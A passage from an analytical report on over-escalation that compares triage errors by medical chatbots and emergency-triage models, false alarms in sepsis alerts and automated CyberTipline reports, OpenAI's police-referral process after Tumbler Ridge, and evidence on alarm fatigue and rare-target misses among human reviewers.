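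Fraile Navarro and colleagues report less about over-triage, but their results suggest that the newer models err in both directions. In 1,440 gradings of the prose answers to patient-style messages, the answer was judged too urgent 170 times (11.8%) and not urgent enough 137 times (9.5%). In a small additional test with triage instructions, two Claude models did worse when allowed to reason at length, mainly because they over-triaged patients who had described only symptoms. The test was run only once, and the team treats the result as a hypothesis.

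Requiring a single-letter answer could plausibly have inflated ChatGPT Health's 65% too. "Stay at home, but see your doctor if it hasn't cleared up in two weeks" is sensible advice for a sore throat, but a chatbot that has to answer with one letter might choose the appointment. Nobody has tested this on ChatGPT Health.

### Newer chatbots

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots in July 2026 and let them answer in prose. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

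A much smaller test followed in September. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 fictional cases of women having cancer treatment and asked three systems whether each patient could stay at home. One of the systems was OpenEvidence, a reference tool for clinicians.

Because an emergency patient can't be over-triaged, the last column of the table leaves the emergencies out.

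| System and test | Too urgent, all cases | Not urgent enough, all cases | Too urgent, emergencies left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, single-answer vignettes | 24.8% | 9.0% | 28.6% |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, respiratory | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, respiratory | 7.3% | 13.3% | 11% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Luna), cancer | 15% | 5% | 3 of 8 cases |
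| OpenEvidence, cancer | 20% | 10% | 4 of 8 cases |
| Gemini Flash 3.6, cancer | 20% | 5% | 4 of 8 cases |

Every row is based on written cases or questions. The 28.6% and 8% rates come from different tests, so the fall between them doesn't show that OpenAI's models improved over six months. Xiao and colleagues accepted a range of triage levels as correct for some questions. Their set also included routine requests for information, such as how to manage a stable condition, which give a chatbot little reason to send anyone to hospital.

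Chatbots don't always err on the side of caution. In the respiratory results, Gemini and Grok under-triaged more often than they over-triaged. Grok under-triaged 11 of the 50 emergencies, and ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four. *Large language models for late-life depression*, which compared ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, also found more under-triage than over-triage. Over-triage ranged from 7.8% to 11.1%, and under-triage from 10.0% to 22.2%.

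In the cancer test, all three systems identified all 12 urgent cases. They over-triaged only women receiving newer drugs such as immunotherapy, whose side effects can be serious and hard to recognise. For example, all three recommended same-day care for a woman too tired to work, whom the specialists would have reviewed within 24 hours. The test had only eight non-urgent cases, so one different answer would change the rate in the last column by more than 12 percentage points.

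### Thessaloniki's emergency patients

In the largest comparison, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) turned the records of 39,375 visits to a university emergency department in Thessaloniki into short English summaries. They used seven models from 2025 to assign each visit one of five urgency levels, then compared the results with the levels the hospital's physicians had given at the time. The models received only text, and some summaries had no vital signs.

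All seven models leaned towards over-triage on average.

| Model | Same level as the physician | Average lean towards urgency, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.74 |

Nedos and colleagues don't report over-triage rates, and the average lean is a poor substitute because over-triage and under-triage cancel out in it. GPT-5 Instant has the smallest lean but still disagreed with the physicians on about 60% of patients. If all its errors were one level, it would have over-triaged about 37% of patients and under-triaged about 22%. The same assumption gives DeepSeek 31% and 9%. The assumption can't hold for Grok or Qwen, whose lean is so large that they must have placed some patients at least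 two levels too high.

DeepSeek's result also leaves out 3,794 patients, nearly a tenth of the total, for whom its answer was in an unusable form. A hospital would have to send those patients to a person too.

GPT-5 Instant leaned towards urgency on the five-level scale, but when Nedos and colleagues asked whether each patient needed a hospital bed, it identified fewer than a quarter of those the physicians admitted. Qwen identified about 79% of them, but also recommended admitting about 43% of the patients whom the physicians sent home. Claude Sonnet 4 was more balanced, identifying roughly 75% of the admitted patients and recommending admission for roughly 24% of those sent home. A hospital that tested a model on urgency and then used it to plan beds could prepare for over-escalation and instead underestimate how many beds it needs.

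### Sepsis alerts in hospital

Software used inside hospitals has a longer record, some of it poor. Epic, the American medical records company, supplied hospitals with a model that scored inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

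| | Sepsis (2,552) | No sepsis (35,903) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (6,971) | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert (31,484) | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and caught 33% of sepsis cases. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught 18%. The model's precision was 12%, so clinicians had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, slightly more than the 6.5 for the imaginary platform.

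Even that makes the alerts look more useful than they were, because clinicians had often started treatment without the software's help. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so there were 38 flagged stays for each patient whose care an alert might have changed. A measure that counts every flagged sepsis patient as a needed escalation includes alerts about patients already on antibiotics, which only add interruptions.

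Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an old version. Sentinel, the remote-monitoring agent, required only 1.6 evaluations per useful alert, but the cases it had to find were also more common. In its test, 22% of readings required action, while 7% of the Michigan stays involved sepsis.

### What people do with the advice

An unneeded referral has little effect if the patient ignores it. The only figure in Alamoudi and colleagues' review on how many patients follow such advice comes from the Dutch app, where six of ten over-triaged users (60%) intended to follow it. With so few users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, and some who intended to call a doctor may not have done so. None of the four studies tracked what happened to patients over time.

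Moore and Liang (2020), in *Costs of Emergency Department Visits in the United States, 2017*, put the average cost of a visit at $530. This is the hospital's cost, not the patient's bill. The average includes heart attacks as well as sore throats, so a visit that ends in reassurance may well cost less.

Suppose the imaginary platform's 5,850 escalations were people whom a symptom checker told to go to an emergency department. If 900 of them had a real emergency, and 60% of those with and without one went, hospitals would receive 540 people with emergencies and 2,970 without. At $530 each, the unneeded visits would cost about $1.6 million, or $2,900 for each person who arrived with an emergency. That is cheap for a condition that kills people who stay at home. The cost would be harder to justify if most of the 540 would have gone anyway, and it doesn't include the effect of longer waits for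 other patients.

ChatGPT Health's over-triage would lead to different costs, since it mostly sent people with minor complaints to a doctor's appointment. The total depends on how many people use the tool, and published accounts conflict. Mount Sinai put the number at about 40 million people a day in its announcement, while OpenAI told Medical Economics that access was still limited. The 40 million figure probably covers health questions asked across all of ChatGPT.

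## What happens when automated reports reach investigators and police?

A patient can ignore a chatbot's advice to see a doctor, but someone whom a company reports to the police has no such choice, and officers have to decide what to do about the report. In the United States, reports of suspected child sexual exploitation go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run since 1998. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 58,000 a day. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them. Online companies sent the rest, and five companies accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

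### Who looks at a report

Federal law requires US companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), online enticement and child sex trafficking when they become aware of them, but not to look for them. The law also doesn't require companies to provide timely or substantive information, as Coffren (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of NCMEC. A company can therefore choose how widely to search and still give investigators very little information about what it finds.

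When a user uploads a photograph, the platform's software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with a list of hashes from known abuse images. NCMEC shares such a list with 78 companies, and its analysts check each file at least three times before adding it. Hashes can find only known images, so some companies also use classifiers that estimate whether a new image shows abuse. Any resulting report then goes through several stages, some of them automated.

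| Stage | What happens | Does a person look? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's detector | Matches the file to a known image or scores it | No |
| Platform's reviewer | Confirms or dismisses the detection | At some companies |
| NCMEC | Software recognises files seen before, and analysts label new ones | Sometimes |
| Police | Officers assess the report and decide whether to investigate | Yes, if they get to it |

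Many of the files companies send to NCMEC are repeats. Of the 55.7 million images and videos they sent in 2025, 21.2 million were unique. NCMEC tries to work out where each offence happened. About 77% of the reports concerned users outside the United States. When NCMEC can trace a report to an American state, it makes the report available to agencies there, including the local Internet Crimes Against Children task force.

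NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. The cases that most need a fast response are therefore rarer in this queue than harmful items are on the imaginary platform.

Reports that nobody at the company has viewed can also be delayed because police and NCMEC need a warrant to open them, which can take days or weeks to get, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. The US Constitution restricts government searches, but an officer who opens a file that a company employee has already viewed generally learns nothing beyond what the employee saw. If only software has examined the file, the officer would be the first person to see its contents. Courts have disagreed about whether an automatic match to a known image removes the need for a warrant.

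Reviewing reports before sending them would avoid much of that delay and also remove false alarms. If the imaginary platform sent its 5,850 escalated items straight to the police, 15.4% of the reports would be harmful items. If its moderators reviewed the items first, confirming 95% of the harmful ones and dismissing 95% of the harmless ones, the police would receive about 1,100 reports, 78% of them harmful. The moderators would wrongly dismiss 45 harmful items. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 292.5 hours, and the police would have to do that work if the platform didn't.

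### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon scans images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) disclosed that it had sent NCMEC 1,098,047 automated reports from these scans in 2025. Its staff reviewed the reports only after they were sent and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, a precision of 0.4%, or 251 reports for each confirmed one. Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671.

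The detector rarely flagged a harmless file, though. In its transparency report, Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800, a false-escalation rate roughly 90 times lower than the imaginary platform's. But only about two files in a million were confirmed CSAM, so false flags still far outnumbered real cases.

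The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". That is sensible for choosing what to leave out of a training set, since losing a harmless picture hardly matters. But Amazon used the same threshold to decide what to report to NCMEC, and it should have set a higher one there because reporting a harmless picture has much worse consequences.

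Even the genuine reports were of little use at first, because none of them named a suspect or a location. NCMEC told Congress that investigators could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). A file collected from the open web doesn't come with a user account, but Amazon later supplied web addresses for the confirmed files where it had them.

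At Amazon Photos, where people store their own pictures, human reviewers by contrast verify each match before Amazon reports it. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025. Amazon counts every report it made outside the training-data scans as confirmed. Amazon Photos and the training-data scans cover different material, and both counts are Amazon's own, so human review may not explain the whole difference. Still, Amazon could have checked the training-data reports before sending them. At ten seconds a file, this would have taken about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work.

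The false alarms also distorted public statistics. Amazon's scans account for 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports connected with AI that companies made in 2025. Companies made only 67,000 such reports in 2024, so the increase looks like a surge in AI-generated abuse. NCMEC's total of 21.3 million CyberTipline reports for 2025 also appears to include Amazon's reports. If it does, at least one in 20 of all reports that year was a false alarm.

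Amazon now has people review these detections before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. A better classifier would help only a little. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a tool that, in early tests with partners, flagged 48% fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones. That nearly doubles precision, and the same improvement would have raised Amazon's from 0.4% to 0.8%.

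### Meta's tips and the REPORT Act

Meta sends more reports than any other company, nearly 11 million in 2025. In February 2026, Fallon McNulty, who heads NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified about their quality before a jury in New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta. According to *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026), she said the reports were often unhelpful and hindered police. She had written to Meta in 2023 that the reports lacked credibility with law enforcement. At the time, she said, about two thirds of the country's Internet Crimes Against Children units were declining to accept them.

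As examples, McNulty said that Meta repeatedly reported the same viral images and memes, and that its reports on hacked accounts identified only the original owner, so officers who followed them up reached a dead end. She also said she had seen improvement over the previous two years or so.

The two-thirds figure comes from testimony and counts police units that had lost patience with Meta's reports. It doesn't measure what share of the reports were wrong. A unit that lacked the staff to sort through the tips might turn them all away even if one in ten was valuable.

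Part of the later growth in reports came from the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. Enticement reports rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports by 323%. NCMEC regards the higher trafficking figure as a more realistic picture of the crime. In its reply to Grassley, Meta (2026) attributes the surge in its own enticement reports partly to the Act and concedes that it made sorting them harder for police.

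Enticement is difficult to detect because a sexual conversation is usually legal if both people are adults. Meta uses a classifier to identify users who claim to be adults but are probably children. NCMEC complained that the classifier produced false positives. Police told Meta that its reports didn't explain why it thought the user was a child, so they didn't have enough evidence to obtain a warrant or subpoena. Since March 2025, Meta has included users' profile text and at least 30 messages from the conversation, in case the user mentions their age. It now marks reports in which the classifier is the only evidence of a child.

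Meta also blames NCMEC for part of the task forces' workload. In September 2025 the two organisations introduced a category for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was meant to file for information and not send directly to the task forces. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent these reports to the task forces anyway until January 2026, and fixing it cut the non-CSAM reports they received by about 45%. Meta gave this account of another organisation's error while defending itself to a senator. If it is right, no improvement to Meta's detector would have removed the misrouted reports.

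Reports about suicidal messages show how hard it can be to satisfy the organisation receiving them. NCMEC criticised Meta for failing to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts on 11 occasions. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to limit such reports to the most urgent cases. Both statements can be true, since asking for fewer reports means accepting that some important ones will not be sent.

### A report police can use may still be wrong

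NCMEC classes a report as a referral if it contains enough information for police to act on, and as informational if it doesn't or if it contains viral images NCMEC has seen many times. In 2025 it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, and NCMEC doesn't explain the difference. Referrals made up more than 80% of either total.

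A referral usually includes details of the user, the imagery and a possible location, but NCMEC can count one without an investigator confirming a crime. The share of reports counted as referrals therefore doesn't measure precision. Even a report that concerns a real victim can be useless to the police.

NCMEC's complaints about eight companies, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published in April 2026, cover very different faults.

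| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Duplicates, unrelated violent content, enticement reports police could not pursue |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routine reports of unrelated content |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No suspect or location |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Too little information about chats |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Unrelated adult and violent content, missing locations |
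| X.AI | Over 135,000 | Too little information about users in over 90% of reports |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Locations in only 4% of reports |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Unidentified victims, too few reports of sadistic exploitation |

TikTok's reports of adults and clothed children were over-escalation in the ordinary sense. X.AI's initial reports lacked some details. It later resubmitted them with fuller information, including locations, which made them more useful but did not change whether the images in them were abusive. Roblox missed cases that members of the public had to report instead. Sending fewer reports would fix some of these problems and worsen others.

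Feedback from police comes closer to measuring precision. The Washington Times (2026) reports that investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they contained too little information to open a case. Those percentages may cover all of Meta's reports, only those about enticement and trafficking, or only those on which police gave feedback. Among Snapchat reports for which NCMEC had police feedback, more than 80% were not actionable. Officers may be more likely to comment on reports that annoyed them, or on cases they pursued, so the share of all reports that police cannot act on could be higher or lower.

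The share of reports that can't be tied to a location has been steadier. More than 10% of industry reports in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offence occurred, and Grassley (2026) cites about the same share for 2024.

By August 2026, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies had "significantly improved" their reporting. Grassley lists specific, useful changes, such as adding port numbers, which help police tell apart people who share an internet connection. But he doesn't say how many more reports police could act on, and his office, which produced the summary, wants credit for the improvement.

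The number of reports is a poor guide too, because when companies stop scanning, both real cases and false alarms drop out of the count. From December 2020, EU law temporarily stopped platforms from scanning for CSAM voluntarily, and NCMEC saw reports concerning EU countries fall by about 58%. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* notes that the exemption that later allowed scanning expired in April 2026.

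### How OpenAI decides to call the police

Threats of violence reach the police by another route. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the stages for ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations or accounts.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss it, act on a violation or ask for a closer look.
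3. Investigators examine a small subset of cases and assess the risk against structured criteria, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

A person is supposed to see every case before it reaches the police. The early stages of triage can over-escalate many cases without creating work for anyone outside the company, but the company's reviewers then read more private conversations.

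OpenAI publishes more about its reports of child exploitation than about its reports of threats. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, around 700 a day, but does not give the number of referrals for violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for giving little detail about how it detects potential attackers.

### Tumbler Ridge

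OpenAI suspended the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, but did not call the police. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, has since explained why to a British public inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, an unsigned summary of the hearing, he said the company had seen no credible and imminent planning. He also said that experts on its legal team make such judgments and that the process has improved since.

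A rule that waits for "imminent" danger can exclude the warnings that leave police the most time, because someone who is eight months from an attack may not have chosen a date. OpenAI's April 2026 policy keeps the word but describes the referral criteria as flexible. Users no longer need to spell out a target, a method and a time if the conversation suggests a serious risk. It is impossible to know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The suspension did end that account's use as a source of information about the user.

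British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, the province wants the company to pay for rebuilding the demolished school and for mental health services, and to release the conversation logs. Eight American states sued in October, alleging more broadly that ChatGPT harms its users, especially teenagers. The province's case penalizes a failure to report far more visibly than anything penalizes an unneeded referral. In Takáts's model of banks, this imbalance leads to over-reporting.

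OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would make more than 800 in a year, over 26 times its reported previous annual maximum.

### What 200 referrals can't show

The table imagines two companies that each refer 200 people.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, planning violence | 20 | 100 |
| Users planning violence whom it did not refer | 5 | 300 |
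| Precision | 10% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 25% |

Company A sends police after 180 people who were planning nothing. Company B sends police after 100 such people and misses 300 others who were planning something. Someone who knows only the figure of 200 can't tell the two companies apart.

If OpenAI published how many cases its software flagged and how many its staff reviewed, outsiders could calculate how many flagged cases go unread and how many reviews it takes to produce one referral. To estimate precision, they would also need to know what the police found. None of these figures would count dangerous users whom the software never flagged. Estimating their number would require checking unflagged chatbot conversations, which means strangers would read the private conversations of people who have given no cause for concern.

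Outcomes are also ambiguous. A referral that prevents an attack can look unnecessary because no attack happened. If officers visit and find nothing, the user may have been harmless or may have hidden the evidence. More informative measures would be how often officers found a weapon or a plan, and how often independent experts who had only the original conversation would have made the same referral.

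OpenAI has announced a Community Safety Report that could supply some of this. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026) reports that the first edition is due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and will include data and anonymised examples. Later editions will follow every six months. The announced contents don't specifically include the numbers flagged and reviewed, or what police found. OpenAI must already have the numbers flagged and reviewed, so it could easily publish them. What police found is harder to collect, since forces in many countries would have to report it to OpenAI. If the report contains only a new total and a few cases in which a referral worked, readers will learn almost nothing about over-escalation from it.

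### How low should the threshold be?

The argument for referring more people to police is that eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, while a police visit takes a few hours. Police can also check things that a chatbot company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. A conversation that falls short of proof might be decisive when combined with what the local police already know.

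But with a lower threshold, a system also reports more people who were writing fiction, venting or asking about the news, and a police visit can harm them. More reports also leave police with less attention for each one. For example, McNulty says that most task forces once refused CyberTipline tips from the company that reported the most.

That second objection is weak at OpenAI's present volume, because two or three referrals a day, spread over several countries, won't overwhelm the police. It would matter more if every AI company adopted a low threshold for referral, or if a legal duty with heavy fines led them to send flagged conversations without review. For now, an unneeded referral harms the person reported more than it burdens the police.

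Suppose a company lowered its threshold and went from 200 referrals a quarter to 2,000, and that 10 of the extra 1,800 people were seriously considering violence. That is 180 visits for each such person, a ratio many people would accept. If only one in ten of those people would ever have attacked, and a visit stops half of the attacks, the extra referrals would prevent one attack for every 3,600 visits. These inputs are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can replace them with real ones. Someone who thinks visits nearly always work would get 1,800 visits per prevented attack, and someone who thinks they rarely work might get 20,000, so two people who value lives and privacy equally could still disagree about where to set the threshold.

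## What does the load do to reviewers?

The police units that stopped accepting Meta's tips reacted visibly to poor reports. A reviewer who still accepts every case but reads each one less carefully is harder to notice. Most of the arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers do equally well whatever arrives in the queue. If a heavier load makes them worse, they may catch fewer real problems when more items are escalated.

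Suppose the imaginary platform's moderators recognise 95% of the harmful items they review. At the present threshold they receive 900 harmful items and find 855. At the lower threshold they receive 970, so lowering the threshold helps only if they still recognise more than 88.1% of them (855/970). The recognition rates in the table are illustrative.

| Recognition at the lower threshold | Harmful items found, of 970 | Change from 855 | Extra reviews per extra find |
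|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 922 | +67 | about 220 |
| 92% | 892 | +37 | about 400 |
| 90% | 873 | +18 | about 830 |
| 88.1% | 855 | 0 | – |
| 84% | 815 | −40 | – |
| 70% | 679 | −176 | – |

The margin is narrow because the lower threshold sends moderators only 7.8% more harmful items. A relative drop of about 7% in the share they recognize cancels that gain, whatever the starting rate, so moderators who began at 80% would break even at 74%. If the software escalated everything, moderators would receive all 1,000 harmful items and would have to keep recognizing more than 85.5% of them.

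A heavy load might make reviewers ignore alerts, overlook rare harms, lose time to interruptions or become distressed. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Crying wolf

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms changed people's fear and protective behaviour by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. In one series of experiments, volunteers received three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) also covers the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false.

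A reviewer's situation is more like the one in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995). In that study, 138 students worked on a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

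Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching, and it is usually a poor strategy. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of guessing which of two lights will come on, when green comes on 70% of the time. Someone who always guesses green is right 70% of the time, but someone who guesses green on only 70% of trials is right 58% of the time. Similarly, a person who answers a random quarter of alarms misses three quarters of the real emergencies.

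Moderators normally see the post before they decide whether to open it, so the experiment is a better guide to people who must leave other work to find out what an alert is about, such as nurses or the users of an AI agent. If the platform's moderators did open items at random, as in the experiment, they would open 900 of the 5,850 at the present threshold and find about 138 harmful ones. At the lower threshold they would open 970 of the 20,770 and find about 45.

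It is also unclear why people match. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* discusses the possibility that they are looking for a pattern in a random sequence. If so, they might stop matching once they were convinced there was no pattern.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) explains that false alarms make people less likely to respond to an alert, while misses make them less willing to trust the system when it gives no alert. If a team raises its escalation threshold to win back reviewers' attention, the additional misses may therefore lead reviewers to check cases that the software had cleared.

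Field evidence is thinner. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act. Alarm fatigue is a familiar complaint in hospitals, but *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) noted that little empirical data supported its existence there. Hospitals certainly have the conditions for it. The same paper reports that over 90% of alarms in children's intensive care and over 70% in adult intensive care are irrelevant to the patient's safety.

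Bonafide's team later analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses looking after 100 children. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or one in 235, required action, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review. The nurses' adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

The nurses were selective about which alarms they ignored. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they responded to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes. Their response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them after eight hours if the increases compound. The video can't show how much of this slowdown came from the alarms rather than from being on their feet all day. The researchers suspected that years of exposure to useless alarms might matter more than exposure in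 the last few hours.

### Too many reminders, or the same one again?

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts needing no action. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The first is overload, in which a clinician receives too many alerts to have the time or attention to tell the useful ones from the rest. The second is desensitisation, in which an alert works well when it is new but becomes less effective over time.

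One study used three and a half years of records from 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings of drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

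The results fit the overload explanation better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits had no detectable effect on acceptance, so being busy apparently did not lower it by itself.

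If clinicians respond less to alerts as they get used to them, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and saw that pattern in only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65. They think acceptance of that reminder fell because patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Embi and Leonard (2012), whose results Ancker and colleagues cite, found it in an earlier trial of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

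The evidence for overload also has a weakness. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another rather than changing how many reminders each received. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have good reasons to put some of them off. Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suggest that a hidden difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take, may explain this result. Such a difference could also distort the 30% figure.

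The researchers also had no practical way to judge more than a million alerts individually, so they used repeated alerts as a proxy for useless ones. Some repeated alerts may be useful, though, such as a second reminder about an overdue cancer screening.

### When harm is rare

Even reviewers who examine every case carefully can become worse at spotting what they are looking for if they seldom see it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions, among other things.

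People seem to miss rare targets partly because they demand stronger evidence before saying yes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some get into the habit of answering "no" too quickly. It should be possible to reverse this kind of shift, but with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a result consistent with this. Wolfe's team tried seven changes, and only giving people occasional bursts of common targets with feedback helped them find rare ones. It also increased their false alarms.

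Professionals are affected too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. They added them slowly enough that the share of cancers in the radiologists' work rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where the share of cancers was 50%.

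The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison is weakened because the clinic and the laboratory differ in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is fair, but interruptions and other duties could also have made them miss more cancers there. The researchers had little choice but to use two settings, because radiologists would notice at once if half their real patients had cancer.

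Rarity doesn't increase misses in every test. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Similarly, a moderator who rarely sees death threats may still recognise an explicit one but overlook a veiled one.

The prevalence that affects a reviewer is the share of harmful items in the queue, or its precision. Triage makes harmful items easier to spot by concentrating them, and lowering the threshold reverses some of this benefit. As precision on the imaginary platform falls from 15.4% to 4.7%, each unneeded escalation makes the harmful items around it a little easier to miss. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference a drop from 15% to 5% makes, since most experiments compare 50% with something very low.

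### What alerts interrupt, and what an override rate hides

Dismissing alerts can take little time. A typical clinician in the New York records received roughly 5,200 reminders and drug warnings a year, which would take about seven hours to dismiss at five seconds each. Their effect on the work they interrupt is probably the bigger problem. In hospital interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

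Bedside alarms are much more frequent. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a neonatal unit in Kenya, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Even an alarm that stops before a nurse reaches the cot interrupts her. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some hospital staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

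Evidence on alerts per shift is weaker. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in which British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study used self-reports from a single point in time. The review also credits Ancker and colleagues with a theory of fast and slow thinking that their paper doesn't contain, so its account of the British study needs checking against the original.

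Hospitals more often report the override rate, the share of alerts that a clinician dismisses without doing what they recommend. Ancker and colleagues cite a range of 49% to 96%. It's tempting to conclude that between half and nearly all of the alerts were useless, but an override can mean several things:

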